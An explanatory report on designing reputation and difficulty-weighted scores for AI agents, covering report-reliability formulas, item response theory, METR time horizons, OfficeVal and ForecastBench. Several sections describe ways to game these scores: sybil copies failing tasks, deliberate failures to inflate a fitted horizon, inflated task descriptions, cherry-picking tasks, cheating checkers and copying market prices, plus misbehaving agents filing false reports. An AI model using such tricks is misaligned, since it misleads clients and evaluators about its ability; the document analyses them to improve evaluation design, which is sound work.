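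The model has no variable for difficulty, but it shows why a reputation built on easy tasks is less reassuring, partly because the agent can replace it quickly. For the patient agent with δ = 0.95 and business of 1, honesty is worth 1.2 and cheating brings in 0.65 after the restart cost. If the agent gets its full business back n periods after the theft and earns nothing in between, cheating is worth 0.65 + 1.2 × 0.95ⁿ in total, which exceeds 1.2 when n is 15 or less. If trivial jobs bring its business back in five periods, keeping the agent honest would take a deposit of about 38 percent, even if holding the deposit cost nothing.

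An agent's reputation may also attract work from which it can earn little honestly. The weaker agent in the first example succeeds at task A 90 percent of the time but at task C only 5 percent. If its record on A brings it jobs like C, and clients pay only for success, honest work is worth about 0.06 to it instead of 1.2, so it has little to lose by taking the money. Giving less credit for easy tasks would reduce both problems, because agents would take longer to rebuild their reputations and would attract less work that they cannot do.

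### Mixing valid and false reports

An agent can also use good behaviour to offset bad behaviour without changing its name. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study this in simulations where agents compete and can report one another for breaking rules. They made some agents misbehave by training them on bad advice and insecure code. In simulated social media marketing and chatbot competition, many of these agents' reports were false, although they hadn't been trained to make false reports. When any report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

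Ye and Steinhardt therefore give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability score of 2/3. Each time an agent reports a target, the platform adds the agent's score to that target's total, and it investigates once the total reaches 2/3. If an agent files one valid report for every two false ones, its score falls toward 1/3 but never below it, so any two of its reports against the same target are enough to trigger an investigation, however many false reports it has filed. Easy valid reports, like easy promises, raise a score that the agent can then use elsewhere.

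Counting each false report k times lowers this floor but doesn't remove it. With k = 3, for example, an agent whose reports are half valid and half false settles at 0.25. Under Ye and Steinhardt's stronger rule, the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. The table applies all three rules, with k = 3, to agents with different records.

| Record | Equal weight | False reports count triple | Growing penalty |
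|---|---|---|---|
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 valid, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 95 valid, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The growing penalty stops an agent from mixing valid and false reports indefinitely. In the simulations, it separated good agents from bad ones better than equal weighting did in 10 of 12 settings, and it ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of them. A harsher method, which removed any agent whose report failed a check, did better in several settings where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that made honest mistakes.

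The last two rows of the table show a drawback of the growing penalty. Both agents are right 95 percent of the time, but the one that has filed ten times as many reports has a much lower score, because the penalty depends on the number of errors, not their rate. This matters little over the 15 rounds of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but it would matter in a long-running market. The busier agent would also do better under a new name, starting with a score of 2/3. The simulations do not test this, because no new agents join.

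The growing penalty would strongly favour easy tasks if it were applied to promises. After 100 attempts, an agent that promised task A would score about 0.91, and one that promised task C would score about 0.01. A false report is misconduct, but a failure at task C may be an honest attempt at something hard, so a heavy penalty suits promise scores only if the system can distinguish the two.

### The identity objection

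Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language model agents are the wrong kind of thing to have reputations. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The agent must keep a persistent identity, behave consistently over time and interact repeatedly. The agent and its community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. A bad reputation must leave the agent worse off, and the agent must not be able to get a new identity easily. Others must also learn from seeing it punished.

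People meet most of these conditions because each has one body that lasts, suffers and is hard to copy. A language model agent consists of parts such as a model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and its owner can replace any of them. New instructions can change its behaviour at once. It does not learn from punishment unless someone stores the lesson for it, and anyone with the files can copy or delete it. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot govern such agents, and that developers should instead constrain and monitor the agents' actions in real time.

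In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that the owner can transfer, and the owner can also edit the description the token links to. Someone could build up a good record with one model, then sell the token to a buyer who runs a worse model under the same score. One agent can also have several reputations. The *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* post describes its author's agent, which is on three blockchains and has a separate identity and reputation on each.

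One reply is that the score need not influence the AI model if it influences the owner. Firms also replace their staff and equipment, but they still protect their names because a good name brings in money. Gatta and colleagues' model requires only that whoever controls the agent loses future income or a deposit by cheating. Experiments by Shi and colleagues also suggest that some AI models adjust their behaviour when they can see past rounds, though not always for the better.

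This reply works better for incentives than for prediction. An owner who fears losing business has reason not to swap in a worse model, but a client still cannot tell from the score whether the owner has done so. Reducing the weight of old evidence over time helps a little. With λ = 0.85, as in the simulated labour market, old evidence keeps only about 20 percent of its weight after ten jobs, but that may be too slow if the first job after a swap is an audit of a $10 million contract. A registry could also start a new record whenever the model or its instructions change, but it would have to detect the change, and honest owners would lose their records whenever they upgraded.

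The reply also depends on the owner being unable to easily drop a name and start again under a new one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than making every newcomer pay dues before others trust it. A period of honest work at the bottom of the market can serve as those dues, but only if the work is a burden to the newcomer, and a thousand trivial jobs are almost no burden to an agent that can do them overnight.

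## Weighting AI tasks by pass rate, item response theory and human completion time

To give more credit for hard jobs, a reputation service must first measure how hard each job is. It can count how many other agents succeed at the job, fit a statistical model that estimates job difficulty and agent ability together, or time people doing the same work.

### Credit for succeeding where others fail

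The simplest difficulty weight is one divided by the pass rate. If a share r of the reference pool completes a task, an agent that keeps a promise to do that task receives

credit = 1 ÷ r

and an agent that breaks the promise receives nothing. Suppose the pass rates for tasks A, B and C are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20.

| Task | Agent's chance of success | Pass rate of the pool | Credit if kept | Expected credit |
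|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

The agent now scores highest by promising C, which is also the task the user most wants done. The weaker agent from the first example succeeds at A 90 percent of the time and at C 5 percent. Its expected score is 0.95 for A and 0.25 for C, so it still promises A. Its score is now well below the stronger agent's 2.50, although its fulfilment rate was higher.

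An average member of the pool expects r × 1/r = 1 credit on every task. The score therefore measures an agent's advantage over the pool, and an agent can raise it by looking for tasks where that advantage is large, regardless of their value to anyone. If an agent can write a correct Latin limerick 90 percent of the time and only 5 percent of the pool can, it expects 18 credits per limerick. Luck also matters more, because one success at a task with a pass rate of 0.01 brings 100 credits, as much as 40 average promises of C.

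An agent's owner can also make an easy task look hard. Suppose the pool has attempted A 100 times and succeeded 95 times. The owner then runs copies of the agent under other names, and they hand in blank files for A. This costs almost no money because the copies do no work. After 217 such failures, the pass rate falls to 95 ÷ 317, or 0.30. The original agent's expected credit for each promise of A is then 0.98 ÷ 0.30 = 3.27, more than for an honest promise of C.

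Rivals who promise task A earn the same inflated credit, so the trick gives the owner the biggest advantage on a task that nobody else attempts. The owner could invent such a task, have the copies fail at it 19 times and succeed once, and then earn 20 credits for every later success.

A platform can prevent this by running a fixed pool of agents itself and ignoring everyone else's attempts, but a fixed pool goes out of date quickly. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists a machine learning task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in every run and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed in every run. If the task were weighted by the older model's pass rate, the newer model would get very large credit for a task it passes reliably.

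Pass rates also depend on which agents attempt a task. C's pass rate may be 0.50 if only strong agents try it, and A's may be 0.90 if only weak ones do. The credit for C would then fall from 5 to 2, even though the task is no easier.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the difficulty of a task from the ability of those who attempt it. In its two-parameter model, the chance of success is

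P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. The discrimination parameter a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Fitting the model means finding the values of θ, a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the ability of the agent that succeeds at A, B and C with probabilities of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50 to 0. If a is 1 for every task, the three difficulties are about −3.9, −1.4 and 0.

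Suppose a new agent keeps one promise of A and one of B, and breaks one of C. With a equal to 1, its most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of kept promises is two. That number is 2.28 at an ability of 0 and 2.00 at −0.62, so the estimate is −0.62. The standard error is about 1.4, which means that three promises are hardly enough to distinguish a very good agent from a very bad one.

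Some promises reveal more than others. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the logarithm of the outcome's probability is y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P). Its slope in θ is a(y − P), which shows how strongly the outcome pulls the estimate up or down. The variance of that pull is the information in the promise:

information = a²P(1 − P)

For an agent with an ability of 0, a promise of A gives 0.0196 units of information, B gives 0.16 and C gives 0.25. A success at A gives little information because nearly every agent succeeds at it. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so cutting it to 0.5 takes 16 promises of C or about 204 of A. The factor P(1 − P) is also the average Brier penalty of an honest forecaster, so a Brier score discourages an agent from promising the tasks that give the most information about its ability.

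Discrimination can matter as much as difficulty. If the discrimination, a, equals 1, an agent that keeps 90 percent of its promises of A has an ability of about −1.7 and should succeed at C 15 percent of the time, but the weaker agent in the first example succeeded only 5 percent of the time. Setting a to 1.73 for task C fits both agents. It also triples the information in a promise of C to 0.75, because the task now separates the agents more sharply.

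### When the estimate survives self-selection

Choosing easy tasks does not help an agent much under this model. When the stronger agent promises task A, a success pulls its estimate up by 0.02 and a failure pulls it down by 0.98, so 98 successes and 2 failures cancel out. On task C, the pulls are 0.5 up and 0.5 down, so equal numbers of successes and failures cancel out. If the difficulties are right, the agent gains nothing on average from either choice.

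Short records are an exception. An agent that has kept every promise has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits its record better. Platforms can solve this by assuming that a new agent is near the average, but weak agents can then raise their estimates by choosing easy tasks. Suppose every agent starts with an expected ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent whose true ability is −1.7 keeps about 18 of 20 promises to do the easy task A, or 3 of 20 promises to do the harder task C. Its estimate is −0.98 with A and −1.30 with C, because results on A give less information about ability, which leaves the estimate closer to 0. Ranking agents by the estimate minus two standard errors reverses the order, with scores of −2.4 for A and −2.3 for C.

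Guessing is more damaging. Suppose an agent that knows nothing answers four-option questions with a difficulty of 3 and gets a quarter of them right. Its estimated ability would be 1.9, well above the stronger agent's 0. Harder questions would raise the estimate further, since the guesser would still get a quarter right. Test designers can add a third parameter for the chance of a correct guess. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to guessing is cheating a faulty checker, which can be as easy on hard tasks as on easy ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs that cheat before publishing a result.

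Fitting the model also requires agents to attempt some of the same tasks. If one group attempts only task A and another only task C, adding 5 to the first group's abilities and to the difficulty of A leaves every predicted chance unchanged, so the records can't be used to tell which group is better. Agents that choose their own tasks may have few tasks in common.

Finally, the item response model gives each agent a single ability, although agents are better at some kinds of task than others. METR estimated the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. A handful of tasks that reward optimization explain almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR suspects that it is just very good at optimization. An agent with this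 strength that could choose its tasks would promise mostly optimization, and its ability estimate would then be too high for a client who needed other work.

### Predicting success on tasks the model has not seen

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks from METR. Their model uses one slope for all tasks and systems. When a task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty, b, they predict b from the time a skilled person needs to complete it, allowing for extra variation between families of similar tasks and between tasks within a family.

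To test the model, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time, and predicted the results on it. They compared its predictions with those of a simpler model in which difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their model had a better average on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier and log scores. Much of the improvement came from AI systems that could handle tasks of about 2 to 15 minutes, so the advantage for today's stronger systems may be small.

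METR ran a similar test, leaving out one task family at a time. A model with the same slope for every AI system predicted the left-out results best, better than a model with a separate slope for each system. With only about 230 tasks, the separate slopes added more noise than accuracy.

These models predict the average result for tasks of a given length better than the result of a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI system repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 percent that the simpler model implied if runs were independent. A system that succeeds once at a task will therefore probably succeed again, so ten successes at the same task are much weaker evidence of general ability than successes at ten different ones. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives repeated runs less weight for this reason.

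Item response theory can also combine results from many benchmarks, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. A high place on that index does not guarantee useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both led it, but Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that they and four other models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

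### Timing people on the same tasks

METR's own measure of AI ability, the time horizon, uses human time directly. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is expected to complete half the time. METR's formula is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon and β is its slope. This is the item response formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI system and not to the task. When t equals h, P is 0.5. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

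To find t, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task. They have about five years of experience on average, usually receive the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, t is two hours.

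METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling about every 131 days since 2023. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

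Human completion times are less certain than they may appear. METR had no valid human timing for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Timings were missing most often for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR says people had completed only 5 under timed conditions.

Even a measured time depends on how METR treats failed human attempts. An engineer who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes that engineer more than six hours, but averaging only the successful times leaves this out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises the AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Neither change moved the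 doubling time by more than 10 percent, because such errors change the horizons of old and new systems by similar factors. These errors would still distort a promise score, which needs the right difficulty for each task.

Human completion times also depend on people's motivation and tools. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different horizon, meant to show when AI reaches human level. This horizon would be only 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR timed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on one set of research tasks, which probably shortened their times and made those tasks look easier.

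### Paying timers for speed

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pay people to work fast on the 100 office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark from the Chinese company Baidu. The tasks include reformatting papers and turning pictures of tables into spreadsheets, and take people 2.32 hours on average.

Each task goes to two workers, chosen at random from a group of 20. An expert checks the result, and a worker who fails the check must revise the file while the clock keeps running. If one worker takes more than 1.3 times as long as the other, a third also does the task. The official time is the average of the two shortest valid times. If the first two workers take 2 and 3 hours and the third takes 2.4, the official time is 2.2 hours. METR's geometric mean, taken over all three times, would give 2.43 hours.

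Workers earn points for speed. When neither of two workers needs to revise, the faster one gets 2 points and the slower one gets 1 if their times differ by more than a factor of 1.3; otherwise each gets 1.5. A worker who had to revise gets none. Those in the top quarter for the day earn 1.5 times the base salary, and those in the next quarter earn 1.25 times.

This protocol avoids METR's problem with failed attempts because workers must continue until their file passes. But the expert cannot check every detail. When Zhou and colleagues later graded the files with a stricter computer program, even the best human file scored zero on 29 percent of the tasks. Some of the official times are therefore for work that a demanding client would reject.

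Zhou and colleagues also use the times as difficulty weights. If the benchmark grades a four-hour task as half complete, the agent earns two hours of credit. The table shows the ordinary score, out of 100, and the credit, out of about 232 hours.

| Who did the tasks | Ordinary score | Hours of credit | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human file | 27.8 | 54.5 | 23% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 13.0% |
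| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 34.7 | 14.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 27.1 | 11.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 30.8 | 13.3% |

Weighting by time moves GLM-5.2 from first to fourth among the AI models and MiniMax M3 from last to third. But only 0.7 hours separate the two, and the longest task alone is worth 8.35 hours, so a few tasks could easily reverse their order.

### Where human time and difficulty for AI diverge

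In OfficeVal, both people and AI models scored lower on longer tasks, and the drop was steeper for the models. Human completion time is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty there, but the type of work matters too. Several models came close to human scores on spreadsheets, which an agent can edit with code. Models did worse on presentations and on requests to make a document look better.

On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A score that gave a 30-minute task ten times the credit of a 3-minute one would give the longer task too much credit for its difficulty. An agent could then raise its score by promising only tasks that take humans close to 30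 minutes.

Human completion time is less closely related to AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found little connection between the two on video understanding, and another study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Tasks that call for judgment can also be harder for AI than their length suggests. In one test in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

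Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps may partly reflect different ways of measuring, but they are large enough to make it risky to predict an agent's reliability in an office from its horizon on tidy tasks.

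Some software tasks may be trivial for an agent and others impossible, even if they take people about the same time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the human times and gave each task a 50 percent chance would average a Brier score of 0.25. One who knew GPT-5's true chance on each task would average 0.083 or less, because only the mixed third would be uncertain.

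### Difficulty predicted before anyone tries

Most promises in a real market are for new jobs, which have no pass rates or human completion times, so someone must predict their difficulty from the description.

METR tested such predictions on tasks whose completion times staff or experts had estimated before people did them. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true time, which METR inferred from the people's results, compared with a factor of about 3 for a single person's timing. An expert's estimate is therefore not much less accurate than timing one person, and it costs far less. Averaging four people's times narrows the factor to about 1.6 if their errors are independent.

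An error of this size has a limited effect on the predicted chance of success. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at little more than an hour. Predicted success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and cutting a task's length from 12 hours to 3 raises it only from 50 to about 69 percent.

Errors in time estimates matter much more when agents choose their tasks and earn credit in proportion to the estimates. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person two hours, and an expert's estimates have errors as large as METR found. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about ten hours. An agent that recognizes which task the expert overestimated can promise to complete that task and collect five times the credit it deserves. If four people had timed each task instead, the agent would typically collect only about 1.8 times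 the credit it deserves.

The same problem affects METR's longest tasks, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its human time was overestimated. One of METR's corrections for errors in the human times cuts the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent.

Experts also price and weight the work in OfficeVal. For about a fifth of the tasks, the person who proposed the task set its price. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the highest or lowest estimate if it was at least twice as far from the middle estimate as the opposite extreme was. Estimates of $4, $5 and $12 would therefore give a price of $4.50, the average of the first two. Within each task, a simple requirement earns 1 point, a medium one 3 and a difficult one 5. An agent therefore earns more points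 for doing the hard parts of a job, provided the experts can tell in advance which parts those are.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models to estimate how long its machine learning tasks would take a typical AI researcher working without AI help. A single curve fitted the resulting horizons well for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. But this fit is weak evidence that the individual estimates are right, because the doubling time would barely change if every estimate were three times too long.

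### What an agent can influence

An item response model is harder to manipulate than a pass rate, which an owner can lower by adding copies of an agent that fail at task A. If the copies fail at everything, the model estimates that they have low ability, and their failures barely affect A's estimated difficulty. To make A look hard, the copies must succeed at difficult tasks but fail at A, which takes real work. Even then, if weak agents succeed at A while apparently strong ones fail, the two-parameter model lowers A's discrimination, so the task counts for less. The version with one slope for all tasks can't make this adjustment.

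Failing on purpose can also raise an agent's own time horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on those tasks had flattened its fitted curve, so the curve reached 50 percent at a longer task length. An owner could exploit this by having the agent fail a few trivial tasks. The same change nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to more than 2 hours, so reporting both horizons would make deliberate failures easier to notice. Using one slope for all AI systems would mostly remove the incentive, because one agent's failures would hardly change the shared slope.

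An agent can't influence how long people take on a task unless its owner also hires or pays the people being timed. But it can choose tasks for which the human time is misleading. The people METR times know nothing about a project when they start, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An agent that wrote a program last week may be able to repair it in minutes and still get credit for the two hours that someone new to the code would need.

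Predicted difficulty is easier to influence if the agent or its owner writes the task description. They can make a routine repair sound like a research project, especially to an expert who spends five minutes on the estimate. If a language model makes the estimate, the owner can run the same model privately and reword the description until the predicted difficulty rises.

An agent can also exploit any of these measures, without changing them, by choosing tasks that suit its strengths. GPT-5 succeeded at about half of the tasks near its time horizon. If it could identify the third it always completed and promised only those, it would keep every promise and roughly double its credit for work of that length. Better estimates of human time would not prevent this, because the tasks do take people about two hours. The platform would have to choose the tasks itself, or at least be able to predict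 as well as the agent can which tasks suit the agent.

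## ForecastBench: scoring forecasters who answer different questions

Forecasting contests have the same problem when entrants can choose which questions to answer. Entrants give probabilities for public events, such as elections or interest rate decisions, and the organizers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known.

### Questions a forecaster should skip

The Brier score rewards honesty on any one question, but Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that it also rewards forecasters for skipping questions. An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which rises until q reaches 0.5 and then falls. If a forecaster's average penalty so far is p(1 − p), with p below 0.5, any question with a probability between p and 1 − p has a higher expected penalty, so answering it would probably make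 the average worse. The forecaster should skip all such questions, even when they know the probability exactly.

Suppose an agent has promised only task B and has always honestly stated its 80 percent chance of success. Its average penalty is about 0.16, or 0.2 × 0.8, so it should skip any task with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, including task C. It should promise A instead, but each promise of A lowers its average and widens the range it should skip. Once half its promises are A and half are B, the average is about 0.09 and the range runs from 0.10 to 0.90. That range includes B, so the agent ends up promising only A.

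By then, even success at B would raise the agent's average penalty. Sempere and Lawsen also show that a forecaster with an average penalty of b² will raise that average by stating any probability between b and 1 − b, whatever happens. The agent's average on A is 0.0196, or 0.14², so this range runs from 0.14 to 0.86. If it promises B at 0.8 and keeps the promise, its penalty is 0.04, about twice its average.

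Some sites use a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's penalty minus the crowd's. This removes much of the advantage of choosing easy questions, but it can still reward forecasters for skipping some. If the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and a forecaster knows it will not happen, the forecaster can beat the crowd by at most 0.005, even on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average. Such a forecaster would worsen their average score by answering this question, even though they know the answer.

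A site can remove this incentive by adding up relative scores instead of averaging them, but then forecasters can gain by copying others. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 0.4 and 0.8, and a third, who knows nothing about it, enters their average of 0.6. If the event happens, the copier's penalty is 0.16 and the others average 0.20. If it does not happen, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.40. The copier gains 0.04 either way, and would gain something whenever the others disagree. Copied forecasts also slow the crowd's response to news, because they stay in the average after the facts have changed.

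Good Judgment Open compares each user's Brier score with the median score instead of the mean, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. On a yes-or-no question, someone who copies the median forecast would therefore roughly break even.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, calculated that a bot that only copied the community's median forecast would have won one of its tournaments and taken about 15 percent of the prize pool. Metaculus responded by hiding the median for a period after each question opens.

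### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a contest for AI forecasters that also compares them with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions from prediction sites, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which FRI generates automatically from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia.

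Entrants cannot choose among these questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that every team in a round downloads the same 500 and has a day to answer. Entrants answer different sets because they arrive at different times. The superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, before most of today's models existed.

That difference can outweigh the differences between forecasters. In Murphy's tests of forecasting agents (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026), question difficulty accounted for 62 percent of the variation in performance. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2 percent of the variation in its main set of Brier scores to the question and 0.5 percent to the model. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only seven models.

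FRI therefore ranks entrants by a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Lower scores are better, as with the ordinary Brier score. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two ways of estimating difficulty, one for each kind of question.

For dataset questions, FRI uses a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and finds the numbers that fit all the scores best. Here is a small invented case:

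| Forecaster | Penalty on question 1 | Penalty on question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.06 | did not answer |
| Older model | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | did not answer | 0.17 |

The older model answered both questions, and its scores imply that question 2 is 0.10 harder. The newer model would then have scored about 0.07 on question 1, only 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although the raw gap between them is 0.11. But the older model is the only link between the two questions, so if it was unlucky on question 2, the newer model gets undeserved credit. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters relies entirely on such links, because the two had no questions in common.

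For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the average difficulty is 0.08. One forecaster gives 0.95 to an event the market prices at 0.90, and another gives 0.45 to an event the market prices at 0.40. Both events happen.

| | Forecast | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0725 |
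| Hard question | 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0.36 | 0.0225 |

Both forecasters were 5 points closer to the truth than the market. The adjustment gives the second forecaster more credit because the Brier score squares errors and the market's error was larger in the second case.

A little algebra shows why this removes the attraction of easy questions. If the true probability is p, the forecaster states q and the market price is m, the expected adjusted score is

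(q − p)² − (m − p)² + average difficulty.

The term p(1 − p), which made A look better than C, appears in both the forecaster's expected penalty and the market's, so it cancels. Honest forecasting still gives the best expected score, since the forecaster controls only q. If the market prices A, B and C correctly, an honest forecaster expects the same score on all three. A forecaster who could choose questions would now look for those where the market is furthest from the truth.

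ForecastBench also limits how far entrants can choose their questions by leaving some blank. According to a pseudonymous reanalysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a model must answer 95 percent of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and FRI fills each gap with a forecast of 0.5. Forecasters can therefore never expect a blank to score better than their honest answer. Compared with forecasting the true chance p, a blank worsens the expected score by (0.5 − p)², which is 0 if p is one half and 0.23 if p is 2 percent. The usual alternative is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered, as the software guide *Handling missing forecasts* describes, but superforecasters and new models have no questions in common.

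FRI tested the adjustment in simulations, where the true ranking of forecasters was known. Dominus reports that the adjusted score's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer score, which compares the logarithm of a forecast with the average logarithm of everyone else's. It was 0.78 for an absolute version of the Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement on a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The simulations included a less favourable case for the adjustment, in which some forecasters answered questions whose difficulty for the market differed from their difficulty for forecasters. They could not include every way real entrants would respond to the score.

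### The Brier Index

In March 2026, FRI began publishing the results on a scale where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

Perfect foresight scores 100, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50. ForecastBench puts the adjusted Brier score into this formula.

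Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers spotted the error. With a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the absolute error, so forecasters can improve their expected score by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe. This incentive shrinks as the number of questions grows. FRI calculated that for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70 percent, the best report is already very close to 70 percent. The distortion is negligible for a model with hundreds of answers, but if a reputation service used the index, its newest agents, with few scored answers, would have an incentive to exaggerate.

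### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, FRI's own prompts for market questions include the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Some models largely repeated it. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half its forecasts were within about half a percentage point of it. GPT-4.5 was also the top model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

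The scoring once made copying the crowd's forecast even more attractive. According to a conference presentation by the ForecastBench team (2025), the benchmark scored unresolved market questions against that forecast until the outcome was known, so a forecaster who copied it would have looked almost perfect in the meantime.

The difficulty adjustment gives the same score to a forecaster who copies a number and one who reaches it independently. Vaticinus Research (2026), a developer of forecasting systems, points out in its preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's score doesn't change the rankings when they all answer the same questions. The subtraction helps only when forecasters answer different questions.

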